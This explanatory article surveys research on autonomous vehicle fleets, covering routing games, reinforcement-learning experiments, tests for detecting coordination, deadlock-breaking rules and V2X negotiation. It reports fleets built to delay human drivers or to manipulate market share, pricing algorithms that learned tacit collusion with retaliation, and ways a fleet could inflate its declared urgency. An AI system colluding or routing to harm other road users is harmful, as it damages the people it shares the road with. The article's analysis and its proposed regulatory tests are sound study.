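Taking a busy road breaks no rule, although it slows everyone already on it. One extra car has little effect, but a company that directs hundreds of cars can route them to its own advantage and delay other drivers. Researchers have studied this form of collusion more concretely than any other on the road. Most of the experiments come from Rafał Kucharski's group at Jagiellonian University in Kraków, Poland.

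### Congestion games and marginal cost

In a congestion game, people choose among shared resources, such as roads, that get worse as more people use them. In selfish routing, each driver takes the road that is quickest for them. If all drivers know the travel times and care about nothing else, traffic settles into a Wardrop equilibrium, in which nobody can save time by switching roads. The total travel time is often higher than it has to be, because drivers ignore their marginal cost, the delay that one car adds to everyone else's trips.

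Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, model a city with two roads across a river. If a cars take road A and b cars take road B, the trips last

A: 5(1 + (a/500)²) minutes, and B: 15(1 + (b/800)²) minutes.

Road A is shorter but fills up sooner. With 1,000 drivers, about 755 use A at the Wardrop equilibrium, and the trip takes 16.4 minutes on either road.

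Real drivers also have habits and preferences, so suppose only 600 take A. The trip then takes 12.2 minutes on A and 18.75 on B, for an average of 14.8. A driver who moves from B to A saves about 6.5 minutes. The move adds 0.024 minutes to each of the 600 trips on A, or 14.4 minutes in all, and saves the drivers still on B a total of 7.5 minutes. The other drivers together lose 6.9 minutes, slightly more than the one driver gains. The split is therefore close to the best for the city as a whole, though it leaves drivers on B with longer trips.

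Now a company's autonomous vehicles replace the same proportion of these drivers on each road. The remaining drivers keep to their usual roads. The table gives average trip times in minutes.

| | Fleet | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fleet | – | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| 100 fleet cars, all on A | 13.2 | 15.1 | 14.9 |
| 300 fleet cars, each choosing its own fastest road (all on A) | 15.4 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
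| 300 fleet cars, minimizing the fleet's average (226 on A, 74 on B) | 14.5 | 15.2 | 15.0 |

The fleet of 100 cuts its average by 1.6 minutes, and the 900 human drivers lose about 19 seconds each. If all the cars in a fleet of 300 took A, they would crowd it so badly that they would lose time themselves, so a company that minimizes its fleet's average sends 74 of them by the slower route. This coordination also leaves the human drivers better off than if the 300 cars each chose for themselves.

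The fleet has an advantage only because the other drivers keep to their usual roads. If those drivers switched whenever the other road was faster, both roads would again take 16.4 minutes and the advantage would disappear.

### Fleets under central control

Jamróz and colleagues ran this two-road city as a simulation. The 1,000 drivers learned from their own trips for 200 days, and then a fleet replaced some of them. Each morning the operator knew exactly how many people would take each road, and chose its own split to minimize

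λ₁ × (total fleet time) + λ₂ × (total human time).

The two weights define the fleet's behavior. A selfish fleet has weights of 1 and 0, a social fleet 1 and 1, and an altruistic fleet 0 and 1. A malicious fleet, with 0 and −1, tries only to slow human drivers down. A disruptive fleet, with 1 and −9, also tries to slow them down but limits its own delay.

Small selfish fleets gained time while human drivers lost it, as in the example. The fleet's gain was largest when human drivers' choices depended heavily on personal taste, and it nearly vanished in heavy traffic. When selfish fleets made up more than around 25% of cars, human drivers gained time too, and more than the fleet did. The example has no such gain because its drivers start so close to the best split.

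Small malicious and disruptive fleets behaved much like selfish ones. Large ones made traffic swing back and forth between the roads and slowed everyone, including themselves. Even so, when people could switch between driving themselves and joining the fleet, the malicious and disruptive objectives left the operator with the largest share of drivers, since slowing down those who drive themselves can make joining more attractive.

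Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling (2025), in *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos*, work out how an operator might do this on purpose. If everyone feels the same about automated driving, the operator can often hold the whole market by copying the routes people would have chosen themselves. If attitudes differ, it does best by varying its routes unpredictably.

Suppose, for example, that a fleet serves 1,000 people on two identical roads. Each morning it sends 700 cars down one road, chosen by coin toss, and 300 down the other. The crowded road takes 25 minutes and the clear one 10. Independent drivers can't tell which road will be crowded, so they average 17.5 minutes. The fleet gives its 300 most reluctant customers the clear road every day. The other 700 always get the crowded road, but they like being driven so much that 25 minutes feels like 15. Nobody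 wants to leave, even though the fleet's customers average 20.5 minutes, three more than independent drivers. If the fleet crowded the same road every day, independent drivers would learn to take the other one, and the 700 would leave to join them.

This work is theoretical and considers parallel roads between one origin and one destination. It assumes that people can join or leave the fleet instantly and that they have no live traffic information, which an independent driver could use to see which road was clear.

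### Cars that learn their own routes

An operator that predicts every driver's choice perfectly is unrealistic, so Kucharski's group also had simulated cars learn routes by reinforcement, trying them out and favoring those that brought a higher reward. Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, used the street map of Csömör, a small town in Hungary. The experiment went like this:

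1. For 1,000 simulated days, 1,200 human drivers made the same trip at the same time each day, choosing among three routes and updating their expectations.
2. Autonomous vehicles then replaced 377 of them. Each had its own neural network, which learned by deep Q-learning to estimate the reward from each route. The cars could observe which routes earlier cars had taken that day but could not communicate.
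3. The autonomous vehicles learned for 3,000 days while the human drivers' knowledge stayed frozen. Then both groups learned for another 2,000.

The team ran the experiment three times with each of six rewards. A collaborative car, for example, gave equal weight to its own travel time and the average for autonomous vehicles, while a competitive one tried to shorten its own trip and lengthen those of human drivers. The table shows how average travel times changed from the period before the switch. A minus sign means shorter trips.

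| Behavior | Autonomous vehicles | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Collaborative | −4.3% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Competitive | −4.6% | +0.8% | −0.9% |
| Social | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Altruistic | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Malicious | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

The first four rows are nearly identical. Cars told to help one another did no better than cars told to look after themselves, and cars told to hurt human drivers did them little more harm. In all four cases the autonomous vehicles crowded onto the best routes, and some human drivers moved to worse ones. The human drivers' loss is therefore a side effect of the cars choosing better routes and doesn't show that the cars were cooperating.

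The altruistic cars were rewarded for lowering the average travel time of everyone on the road around the same time, but that average got worse. A likely reason is that one car's choice of route barely changes the average, so the car can't learn from it whether that choice helped. The same problem would also explain why adding a group average to a selfish reward made so little difference.

*RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's later simulation software and tests it on larger maps. On the Manhattan map, with 12.5% or 20% of drivers switched to autonomous vehicles, those vehicles had shorter trips than human drivers under every behavior tested, even the altruistic one. The advantage was smaller at 20%.

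The Manhattan figures compare autonomous vehicles with the people still driving, not with travel times before the switch, so they need not contradict the Csömör results. If everyone's trip took 20 minutes before, and afterwards autonomous vehicles take 22 and human drivers 25, the autonomous vehicles are faster than the human drivers, but everyone's trip is longer than it was. The two groups may also have had different trips to make. On a map of part of Cologne, though, 40 malicious cars among 100 drivers arrived sooner than before while delaying human drivers, so malicious routing doesn't always slow the fleet as much as it did in Csömör.

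### When the learners never settle

Learning can also unintentionally make traffic worse for everyone. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) built a very simple routing problem in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*. Twenty-two drivers choose between a short road that ends at a yield sign and a slightly longer one that has priority. When all of them take the short road, trips average 53.1 seconds, and no driver can do better by switching.

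A single autonomous vehicle learned to follow the crowd with all seven algorithms tested. When ten vehicles learned at once, five of the seven never found the solution. Some algorithms began to fail with only three to five vehicles learning. With ISAC, one of the five that failed with ten, trips averaged 72.1 seconds for the autonomous vehicles and 71.5 seconds for human drivers.

The two algorithms that succeeded, IPPO and MAPPO, trained for up to 8,000 simulated days, or about 22 years of commuting. When human drivers could also adapt during training, both algorithms settled on the slower road instead, and human drivers averaged 78.0 seconds with MAPPO.

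The yield sign causes much of the difficulty. When a car tries the priority road, it delays cars on the short road. The short road then seems slow to those cars, so they try the priority road too. In one combination of route choices that the researchers examined later, a single car on the priority road delayed another car by 21 seconds.

A company would do most of its training in simulation, so a city wouldn't have to endure 22 years of experiments. Psarou and colleagues reply that no simulator models human route choice well enough, so some learning would have to happen on real streets. They tested standard algorithms in a network where priority makes interference unusually strong. A company could also assign routes with ordinary optimization software. But *URB* (2025), a benchmark with 29 real road networks and four learning algorithms, found that current methods struggle to scale.

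### Adding other drivers' delays to the reward

Kucharski's group then tried putting marginal cost into the reward. After each simulated day, the program removes one autonomous vehicle, replays the day with every other car on the same route, and measures how much time the others save. It does this for each autonomous vehicle in turn. A car's reward becomes

−(own travel time) − β × (delay caused to others),

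where β sets how much the other drivers count. Unlike an average over everyone, this tells a car what difference it made itself.

Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, tested a version of this on the same two roads, again with ten learners among 22 drivers. Their version capped the delay counted for each affected driver so that extreme cases didn't dominate. The table gives average trip times in seconds after training with three algorithms.

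| Algorithm | Autonomous, selfish reward | Human, selfish reward | Autonomous, with delay to others | Human, with delay to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 65.7 | 65.1 | 57.9 | 51.2 |
| MAPPO | 62.0 | 64.4 | 57.7 | 51.1 |
| IDQN | 64.1 | 70.3 | 59.2 | 51.7 |

Both groups gained, and the cars learned in only a few hundred days. The results were almost the same when the reward counted delays to other autonomous vehicles but not to human drivers. The best road for the group was also the best road for everyone, so rewarding the fleet only for reducing its own delays did not harm human drivers.

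On a map of Saint-Arnoult, where the best outcome for each driver isn't the best for the whole town, the effect nearly disappeared. When ten autonomous vehicles chose routes by counting delays to everyone, their combined travel time fell by 0.4%, almost all of it from one car that saved seven seconds. The total for all 111 drivers fell by about five seconds.

In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, with 1,035 vehicles in Ingolstadt, Germany, and 523 in Provins, France. Each vehicle chose among four routes, and the autonomous ones trained for 10,000 simulated days with the REINFORCE algorithm. In Ingolstadt, where 40% of the vehicles were autonomous, selfish learners shortened their own trips by 3.7% and lengthened human drivers' trips by 1.7%. With β at 0.1, the autonomous vehicles'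 trips were 3.8% shorter than before the switch, and human drivers' trips were only 1.1% longer.

The benefit to human drivers is fairly convincing because it was about three times the variation between repeated runs. The evidence here that social cars also help themselves is much weaker, because the additional gain for autonomous vehicles was 0.05 percentage points, while their results varied by about 0.7 points between runs.

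Larger values of β gave worse results. At 0.2, human drivers gained another 0.1 points, but the autonomous vehicles lost 1.3. At 0.5, traffic as a whole was worse off too. This is surprising, because at β = 1 the reward matches the city's interest exactly. A car's own travel time plus the delay it causes others is the total time its presence adds, so any change of route that raises its reward lowers the total by the same amount. The objective is therefore probably not the cause. Delays summed over a thousand cars are a noisy signal to learn from, and the cars may also get stuck in a combination of routes that no single car can improve.

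Social vehicles also do worse than selfish ones when most of the others are selfish. When the team gave the social reward to a random 10% of the autonomous vehicles, their trips became 3.5% shorter, compared with 3.8% for the selfish majority. When it gave the reward to the 10% with the most influence on traffic, their trips became 0.2% longer, while those of the selfish vehicles became 4.2% shorter. A company that adopted the social reward alone would give its rivals a small advantage.

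Computing the reward also takes about 4.1 million extra simulations, because every day is replayed once for each of roughly 414 cars. Rewarding only the most influential 40% of cars in this way cuts the number to about 2.5 million, including the runs needed to identify those cars, and keeps about two-thirds of the benefit to human drivers.

### Which of these is collusion?

A company that has its cars minimize the fleet's average travel time is coordinating them by design. If human drivers are worse off as a result, this is collusion in the sense used here, but it is not emergent, and the company could change it by editing the objective. Two companies that agreed to keep their cars off each other's best roads would also be colluding deliberately, like firms that fix prices. Collusion is emergent only when separate learners come to favor one another without being told to.

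By that standard, the Kraków experiments have not shown emergent collusion. The centrally controlled fleets and the collaborative cars had a shared objective from the start. The selfish learners in Csömör had separate objectives, but they gained by taking good routes, and the study reports no sign that any of them accepted a slower trip to make another's faster.

Economists have come closer with pricing software. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate, and each was rewarded only for its own profit, yet they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and then both gradually raised their prices again. The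 threat of this retaliation made undercutting unprofitable.

Later work found that this depends on how the programs learn. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, showed that programs charged much less if they also worked out what other prices would have earned them. There is also some evidence from real markets. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German gas stations and inferred from their pricing patterns which ones had adopted pricing software. Where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them appeared to have adopted it.

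The routing learners had little chance to develop anything similar. Each car was rewarded only for that day's trip and observed only the choices others had already made that day, so it couldn't punish another car for what it had done the day before. It also shared the road with hundreds of others, so it would have had trouble telling which ones had slowed it down. Two robotaxi companies in one city are more like two gas stations, because they meet every day, keep records, and can recognize each other's cars. An experiment on emergent collusion would need two fleets that remember earlier days and take future rewards into account.

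Rivalry between routing companies isn't necessarily harmful, though. *When Competition Helps* (Geffner, Karpas and Tennenholtz, 2025) presents a routing system in which competition between several route-planning companies leads to the best overall assignment of traffic. The paper starts with a simple two-road network.

### Merges, lanes and curb space

All the routing results come from models and simulations. There appears to be no published field evidence that robotaxis favor one another when choosing routes, merging, using lanes or stopping at the curb. The empty Waymos that circled cul-de-sacs in Atlanta inconvenienced residents, but a shared routing fault explains this without the cars favoring one another.

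The theory extends easily to lane choice. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) models a bottleneck where a central controller decides how the autonomous vehicles choose lanes, taking into account how human drivers will respond. The controller minimizes the total cost to everyone. A company could use the same kind of calculation to minimize only its own cars' costs.

A parked robotaxi could hold a curbside pickup space until another car from its fleet arrived. An observer would probably notice one Waymo replacing another, but good dispatching would produce the same pattern without any deliberate holding. Better evidence would be cars staying longer when another car from their fleet was approaching than when a delivery van was waiting.

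### Telling collusion from efficiency

A fleet's cars can consistently take the fastest roads without coordinating. In the two-road example, 100 cars each minimizing their own travel time would make the same choice as a company minimizing its fleet's average travel time. Harm to human drivers doesn't prove coordination either, because any extra car on a busy road slows the others.

A better clue is a car taking a slower route than it could have. In the fleet of 300, the 74 cars on road B each gave up more than four minutes, which makes sense only if someone was counting the time saved by the rest. An investigator could look for such cars by working out each one's fastest route from the information it had at the time. This would reveal coordination, but not whether it did harm. In that example, the coordination left human drivers better off than if every car had taken its own fastest route.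 To judge harm, the investigator would also have to estimate what human drivers' trips would have been like without the coordination.

A city that knows only the total traffic on each road can sometimes work out how many of the cars belong to a fleet. Jamróz and Kucharski (2025), in *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games*, proved that this is possible, under mild assumptions, if the fleet gives its own time more weight than other people's. It isn't possible if the fleet is social, because such a fleet adds its cars wherever they bring the total closest to the best split, and many different mixtures of fleet cars and human drivers then produce the same counts.

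The proof requires the city to know the fleet's size and objective, and the objective is what an investigator would most want to discover. Counting the cars is easier, at least when they are recognizable, as Waymos are by their roof sensors. Inferring a small fleet's objective from its routes would be hard because small selfish and malicious fleets behave so similarly.

Traffic counts also can't always show whether a central planner is choosing the routes or each autonomous vehicle is choosing its own. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026) shows that autonomous vehicles which each try to minimize everyone's total travel time can produce the same traffic pattern as a central planner, if delays grow at an increasing rate as roads fill.

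A regulator could ask the company for its objective, and a negative weight on other people's travel time would be hard to justify. That would expose a designed policy, but an emergent policy would not appear in any line of code, so the regulator would have to test for it by observing how the fleet behaves.

At a merge, the regulator could compare how often a fleet's cars make room for one another and for other vehicles in similar positions. A difference might be innocent, since a car may predict copies of itself more accurately. The regulator could then have the company replay the scene in simulation, with the merging car moving exactly as before but labeled as an ordinary car. If the difference disappears, the policy is responding to the other car's identity.

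The price-cut experiment suggests another test, this one for collusion between companies. The regulator could run both companies' real policies in a simulation and make one fleet break the apparent pattern for a few days, for example by using roads it normally leaves to the other. If the other fleet only adjusts its routes to save time, it is competing. If it accepts longer trips to slow the first fleet down, and stops once the old pattern returns, the two have probably learned to collude.

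## Ways to break a deadlock without a common designer

Two cars that meet on a narrow street can clear it if one goes and the other backs up, even if nobody controls both. A fixed priority rule, a random waiting time, the way the other car moves, or a message could determine which one backs up. The table compares these remedies for a street one car wide, with space behind each car to back into.

| Remedy | What both cars must share | How it usually fails |
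|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority rule | The rule, and the same reading of the facts it uses | The cars disagree in a near-tie, or one follows a different rule |
| Random waiting time | Readiness to yield once the other has started | Both start at nearly the same moment, or one company shortens its waits |
| Reading the other car's motion | An idea of which outcomes are acceptable | A stationary car reveals little, or a third car is involved |
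| Exchanging messages | A radio system, a message format and some reason for trust | One car lacks the equipment, or a sender exaggerates |

### Fixed priority rules

A priority rule breaks a deadlock at once if both cars apply it to the same facts. Qi and colleagues simulated two cars meeting on a narrow street, with a rule that the car closer to the contested space goes first. When both cars followed the rule, they got through in 76 of 100 runs. The failures came when the cars were almost equally close, because noise and delay could lead them to different answers about which was closer.

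Suppose each car estimates how much closer it is than the other, with a typical error (one standard deviation) of 1 meter. If one car is really 3 meters closer, the two disagree about which is closer in about 0.3% of meetings. If it is only half a meter closer, they disagree in 43%.

A rule works better if it relies on a fact that is rarely ambiguous. Cars that meet head-on face opposite ways, so a shared map could give one direction priority on each narrow street. Signs at narrow bridges in Europe already do this. The rule would sometimes make the wrong car reverse, such as one with three others behind it, but it would rarely leave both cars unsure which should reverse. A company could adopt the rule for its own fleet, but rivals' cars and human drivers wouldn't know about it without a sign or a law.

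A rule also fails when the car with priority can't move. If that car has stopped to wait for remote assistance, the other one keeps yielding and both stay stopped. Priority could lapse after, say, 15 seconds, but both cars would have to start counting at about the same time.

### Random waiting times

Computer networks have long used random waits to settle a similar conflict. When two devices on an early Ethernet cable transmitted at once, each waited a random time before trying again. After each further clash, they chose their waits from a wider range.

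Cars could also break a deadlock by waiting for random times. Suppose two cars each pick a random wait between 0 and 10 seconds, then go unless the other has already started. If a car needs one second to notice that the other is moving, both will start when their waits differ by less than a second, which happens 19% of the time. They then brake and pick again. The chance of three such clashes in a row is only 0.7%. The first car sets off after 3.3 seconds on average. Doubling the range to 20 seconds cuts the chance of a clash to about 10% but doubles the average wait.

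Breaking a deadlock with random waits requires the cars to share very little. It works even between cars running copies of the same software, as long as each draws its wait independently. Two copies whose random-number generators start from the same seed would draw the same waits every time.

However, a company gains by cheating. A car that draws its wait from 0 to 2 seconds will go before one that draws from 0 to 20 seconds 95% of the time. If every company responds by cutting its range to one second, the draws are always less than a second apart and the cars clash every time. Companies would probably need to agree on a minimum range, because they have the same incentive to be bold as drivers in the hawk-dove model.

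Qi and colleagues object that random disturbances may violate safety constraints and don't guarantee that the deadlock will be resolved. The safety objection is weaker if the car randomizes only its starting time and doesn't change its collision avoidance.

### Letting a small difference grow

The opinion-guided strategy that Qi and colleagues published in August 2026 relies on the other car's motion. Each car keeps both outcomes open and holds a number z for its leaning, which is positive if it leans toward going and negative if it leans toward yielding. The two leanings change according to

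z₁′ = −dz₁ + r tanh(k(z₁ − z₂))

z₂′ = −dz₂ + r tanh(k(z₂ − z₁)),

where z₁′ is the rate at which z₁ changes. The first term on the right pulls a leaning back toward zero, which represents indecision. The second pushes it away from the other car's leaning, so a car leans toward yielding when the other leans more strongly toward going. The function tanh(x) is close to x when x is small and levels off at 1 or −1, which limits the push to r.

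To find out when indecision is unstable, let D be the difference z₁ − z₂. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

D′ = −dD + 2r tanh(kD), or nearly (2rk − d)D while D is small.

If r is below d/(2k), the bracket is negative, so any difference between the two leanings shrinks to zero and both cars stay undecided. If r is above d/(2k), the difference grows exponentially until tanh levels off. The sum of the leanings shrinks in either case because the two pushes cancel, so when r is above d/(2k), the cars lose any leaning they shared and end up with opposite ones.

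In one of the paper's examples, d, r and k are all 3. The threshold is then 0.5, and r is six times that. Suppose both cars start out leaning slightly toward going, one at 0.11 and the other at 0.10. If d and r are rates per second, the leanings develop like this:

| Time (seconds) | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | −0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | −0.23 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | −0.42 |
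| 1.0 | 0.91 | −0.90 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The second car switches to yielding within 0.2 seconds. If r were 0.4, just below the threshold, the initial difference would instead shrink by 45% in the first second.

If the leanings start out exactly equal, D stays at zero, as the symmetry argument for identical cars requires. Something has to disturb them, but the disturbance can be tiny, because a starting difference ten times smaller delays the outcome by only about 0.15 seconds. Hardware noise could therefore be enough here, though it wasn't enough to separate the model cars of Kataria and colleagues.

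Two cars might each wait to see what the other will do, for example if their policies were trained with varied partners. Under these equations, the same instability ends the mutual waiting once r is above the threshold and anything disturbs it.

A real car can't directly observe which maneuver another car favors, so it has to estimate this. In the team's merging test, the car treats a speed above the middle of the possible range as a sign that the other car will try to go first. On the narrow street, it compares the other car's velocity with each maneuver that car might be making. This is hardest when both cars have stopped.

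Delay can also make the cars start and stop together for a while. With the constants above, this could happen if each car learns the other's leaning more than about an eighth of a second late, because the leaning they have in common then starts to oscillate instead of dying away. Making the equations ten times slower would allow a delay of about 1.25 seconds, but the cars would then take 10 seconds to separate as far as they do in one second in the table.

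### Merging, robot arms and a narrow corridor

Qi and colleagues tested the strategy in three simulations. In the first, a car on a ramp had to merge ahead of or behind a car on the main road. A pair of speeds counted as safe if whichever car went first would be at least a set distance ahead when the other reached the merge point. The merging car estimated whether the other car meant to go first, took the opposite role, and chose the safe speed closest to its preferred speed. It merged safely in all 100 trials against cars holding a random fixed speed, and in all 100 against cars running the same strategy with a random bias toward one role. It also coped with a car that kept switching between fast and slow in a further run.

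In the second simulation, two robot arms sorted colored cubes into baskets on opposite sides of a table. Each arm had one leaning toward left or right and another toward passing above or below. The arms finished the task in all 20 trials. When one arm always led, they finished in 11 trials, partly because the follower kept waiting when the leader was delayed. With no coupling between the arms, they finished in three trials.

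In the third, the narrow street, two vehicles had to swap places in a corridor with a side space, on a three-by-three grid. At each step a vehicle could go forward, back, left or right, or wait. It lost 1 point for each step and 100 for a collision, and gained 20 for reaching its goal. The software found and kept every pair of actions in which each was the best reply to the other. Where two pairs remained, the leanings determined the choice.

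The table gives the percentage of 100 runs in which both vehicles got through. Plans A and B are the two ways of clearing the corridor, with the vehicles' roles reversed.

| | Vehicle 2: plan A | Vehicle 2: plan B | Vehicle 2: closer goes first | Vehicle 2: opinion-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle 1: plan A** | 100 | 0 | 52 | 100 |
| **Vehicle 1: plan B** | 0 | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| **Vehicle 1: closer goes first** | 48 | 51 | 76 | 100 |
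| **Vehicle 1: opinion-guided** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In this cross-play table, only the opinion-guided strategy succeeded with every partner. It is appealing in practice because one company could adopt it alone and still do better with stubborn rivals. It had no failures in 700 runs, but its true failure rate could still be about 0.4%, which would be high for a large fleet. The team also wrote all the partners, and all of them met the conditions under which the strategy should work.

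### What the opinion-guided strategy assumes

The guarantee covers two vehicles. If three cars compete for one space, they can't all take opposite roles, because if A is opposite to B and B is opposite to C, then A and C have the same role. Qi and colleagues simulated ten vehicles in one neighborhood without a collision or deadlock, but they assumed that each vehicle met at most one other at a time. The robotaxi jams around the Amazon van in 2024 and in Austin in October 2026 involved more than two cars.

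Both cars also need to agree on which outcomes are acceptable and which leanings are compatible. Qi and colleagues compare this to the traffic conventions that drivers learn from experience. The cars need to agree in advance on what counts as yielding, though not on who yields. If one company's cars will reverse into an intersection and another's won't, one car may expect a solution that isn't available to the other.

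The other vehicle must also be rational, in the sense that at every moment it does something that could be part of an acceptable outcome. A car that stops in the only lane and waits for someone to answer its request for help doesn't meet this condition.

The last assumption is that each car infers the other's leaning accurately enough. A brief misreading usually does no harm, because the equations keep moving the cars toward different roles, but a persistent one could leave both cars in the same role.

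A company could still get priority by giving its cars a strong bias toward going, because the car in the merging test took whichever role the other's bias left free. If two companies do this and both add the same bias b inside the tanh, with d, r and k at 3, a small difference between the cars grows at a rate of 18/cosh²(b) − 3. This rate is negative once b exceeds about 1.54, so the difference shrinks and the cars can settle with both leaning strongly toward going. The convergence proof assumes that neither car has a bias, although every trial with random biases succeeded.

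### Negotiating by radio

A car can announce its intention by message before its movement shows it. *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service* (Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues, 2022) explains that the standard safety messages broadcast by connected cars give position and motion but not intentions. V2X, or vehicle-to-everything, means radio links between cars and their surroundings.

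SAE International's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023), known as J3186, adds negotiation. By the account of Monteuuis and colleagues, it works like this:

1. One car sends a request setting out what each participant would do. On the narrow street, it might ask the other to back into a space and wait there.
2. Each participant answers yes or no. A single refusal ends the negotiation.
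3. If everyone agrees, the maneuver starts.
4. A participant can still cancel, for example because of a flat tire.
5. The maneuver is over when each participant has confirmed that its part is complete.

Ambulances and police cars use a separate protocol without negotiation.

Europe's telecommunications standards body, ETSI, is working on a similar service. Its *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024) proposes a format in which each car regularly broadcasts the path it plans to take over about the next 30 seconds. The car can also broadcast requests, which are paths it would like to take, and offers, which are paths it would accept to help others. Each path has a cost between −1 and 1. For the planned path, a positive cost means the car needs cooperation, and a negative cost means it is willing to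 help. The ordinary traffic rules determine which car goes first until the cars agree on something else.

On the narrow street, car A might broadcast a cost of 0.5 for staying put and 0.1 for driving through. Car B might broadcast −0.2 for staying put and 0 for backing up. If B reversed to let A through, A's cost would fall by 0.4 and B's would rise by 0.2, so it makes sense for B to reverse if both companies measure cost on the same scale. The format doesn't define cost in terms of seconds or money.

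Neither service seems close to everyday use. SAE has issued its standard, but Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu (2026), in *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios*, still described the European specification as "ongoing" in January 2026. In their proving-ground test, one car announced a planned cut-in, and the other, a prototype driving itself on a highway pilot system, slowed to make room. *Real-world implementation of maneuver coordination service for unsignalized intersections* (2025) reports another test-track trial, in which central coordination shortened crossing times. A version with negotiation handled less predictable situations safely but needed extra time to coordinate.

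Few cars have the radios. TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026) estimates that in 2025 about 4% of vehicles in China had C-V2X, the cellular version of the technology, even though 20 cities had full coverage. If 4% of the cars on a street had it, both cars would have it in one of every 625 random meetings. At the 25% TechInsights forecasts for 2030, both would have it in one of every 16.

In the United States, the industry association 5GAA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a first "Day One Deployment District" in Atlanta. Even a car with a radio may be unable to negotiate, since ETSI treats simple status broadcasts as the "day 1" function and negotiation as a later step. Waymo, Tesla and Zoox do not appear to have announced that their cars negotiate with one another by radio.

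The choice of radio is itself a coordination problem. ABI Research's *New Vehicle Shipments with V2X by Technology* (2025) reports that C-V2X accounted for 82% of V2X-equipped vehicles shipped in 2025, while Europe has mostly used an older system called DSRC. A car with only one of these radios can't communicate directly with a car that has only the other.

### Busy partners and lost messages

Radio failures may be a smaller problem than traffic. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2024), in *Towards effective V2X maneuver coordinations*, simulated negotiated lane changes on a six-lane highway, following the general framework of J3186. A car trying to change lanes sent another car a request to slow down and make room, repeating it every tenth of a second for up to one second. The table shows how the attempts ended in the lightest and heaviest traffic.

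| Outcome | 10 vehicles per km of lane | 25 vehicles per km of lane |
|---|---|---|
| Successful lane change | 62.3% | 27.0% |
| Partner busy with another maneuver | 9.2% | 24.9% |
| Agreed, but not completed in time | 26.4% | 43.1% |
| Agreed, but the car moved to a different lane | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| Messages lost | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Refusals from busy cars make the service look worse than it was, because a refused car could ask again immediately and each attempt was counted separately. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues propose that a busy car broadcast the time it expects to be free. They also suggest a message for canceling a maneuver that traffic has made impossible, so that a car doesn't keep slowing down for nothing.

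The cars rarely lost messages, partly because they repeated them. If each message had an independent 10% chance of being lost, ten in a row would all be lost once in ten billion attempts. But real losses tend to cluster when the channel is crowded, and in the simulation no other services used the channel.

Negotiation is easier on a narrow street than on this highway because the cars are slow or stationary and a second's delay matters little. The danger is that the final message gets lost and only one car registers the agreement. Repeating messages makes this unlikely but can't rule it out, so a car that has permission to go still needs to check that the other one is backing up.

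### False urgency and auctions for right of way

Every message in the SAE system has a digital signature, which proves who sent it and that nobody altered it, but not that the contents are true. Monteuuis and colleagues identified 16 possible attacks on the service and rated eight of them high-risk. In one, a car separately persuades two others to move into the same space at the same time. In another, a car refuses every request, which would be hard to prove as an attack because the car may have good reasons to refuse.

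If the car with the greater declared need usually goes first, a company could exploit the European cost figures without hacking anything, by setting its cars' declared need higher. Once every company declares the maximum, the cars are tied again. ETSI would require special permission for messages from police and rescue vehicles, which limits false claims to be an ambulance, but there is no such check on an ordinary car's claim to be in a hurry.

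An auction puts a price on the claim. Suppose going first is worth 10 cents to car A's passenger and 4 cents to car B's. In a second-price auction, both cars bid, and the higher bidder goes first and pays the lower bid. If both bid those amounts, A goes first and pays 4 cents. Bidding more than 10 cents could make A pay more than the turn is worth, and bidding less could lose A a turn worth buying. Each car therefore does best by bidding honestly, at least in a single meeting where the money goes to a third party such as the city.

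Paying the driver who waits undermines the auction, even though it seems fairer. B then receives its own losing bid, so it gains by bidding 9 cents instead of 4. Cars could even enter narrow streets hoping to be paid to back out.

The bigger problem is that a bid depends on wealth as well as urgency. If one passenger values time at $60 an hour and another at $12, five seconds are worth 8.3 cents to the first and 1.7 cents to the second. The first would win nearly every time, even when the second was in a much greater hurry. Giving every car the same number of credits, which nobody can buy, would remove the advantage of wealth. But a robotaxi company could then spend its empty cars' credits on its paying riders, so the credits would have to belong to passengers instead of cars. Either way, human drivers would need some way to take part.

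### Negotiating in ordinary language

Some researchers have cars negotiate in sentences instead of fixed message fields. *LangCoop* (2025) argues that natural language can work between cars with different sensors and software, and with human drivers. *CoLMDriver* (2025) describes a complete driving system in which cars negotiate through language models, and reports an 11% higher success rate than existing methods across varied scenarios. According to *SafeCoop* (2025), which studies the safety of such systems, earlier work found that cars could cooperate in many scenarios through language alone, without sharing sensor data.

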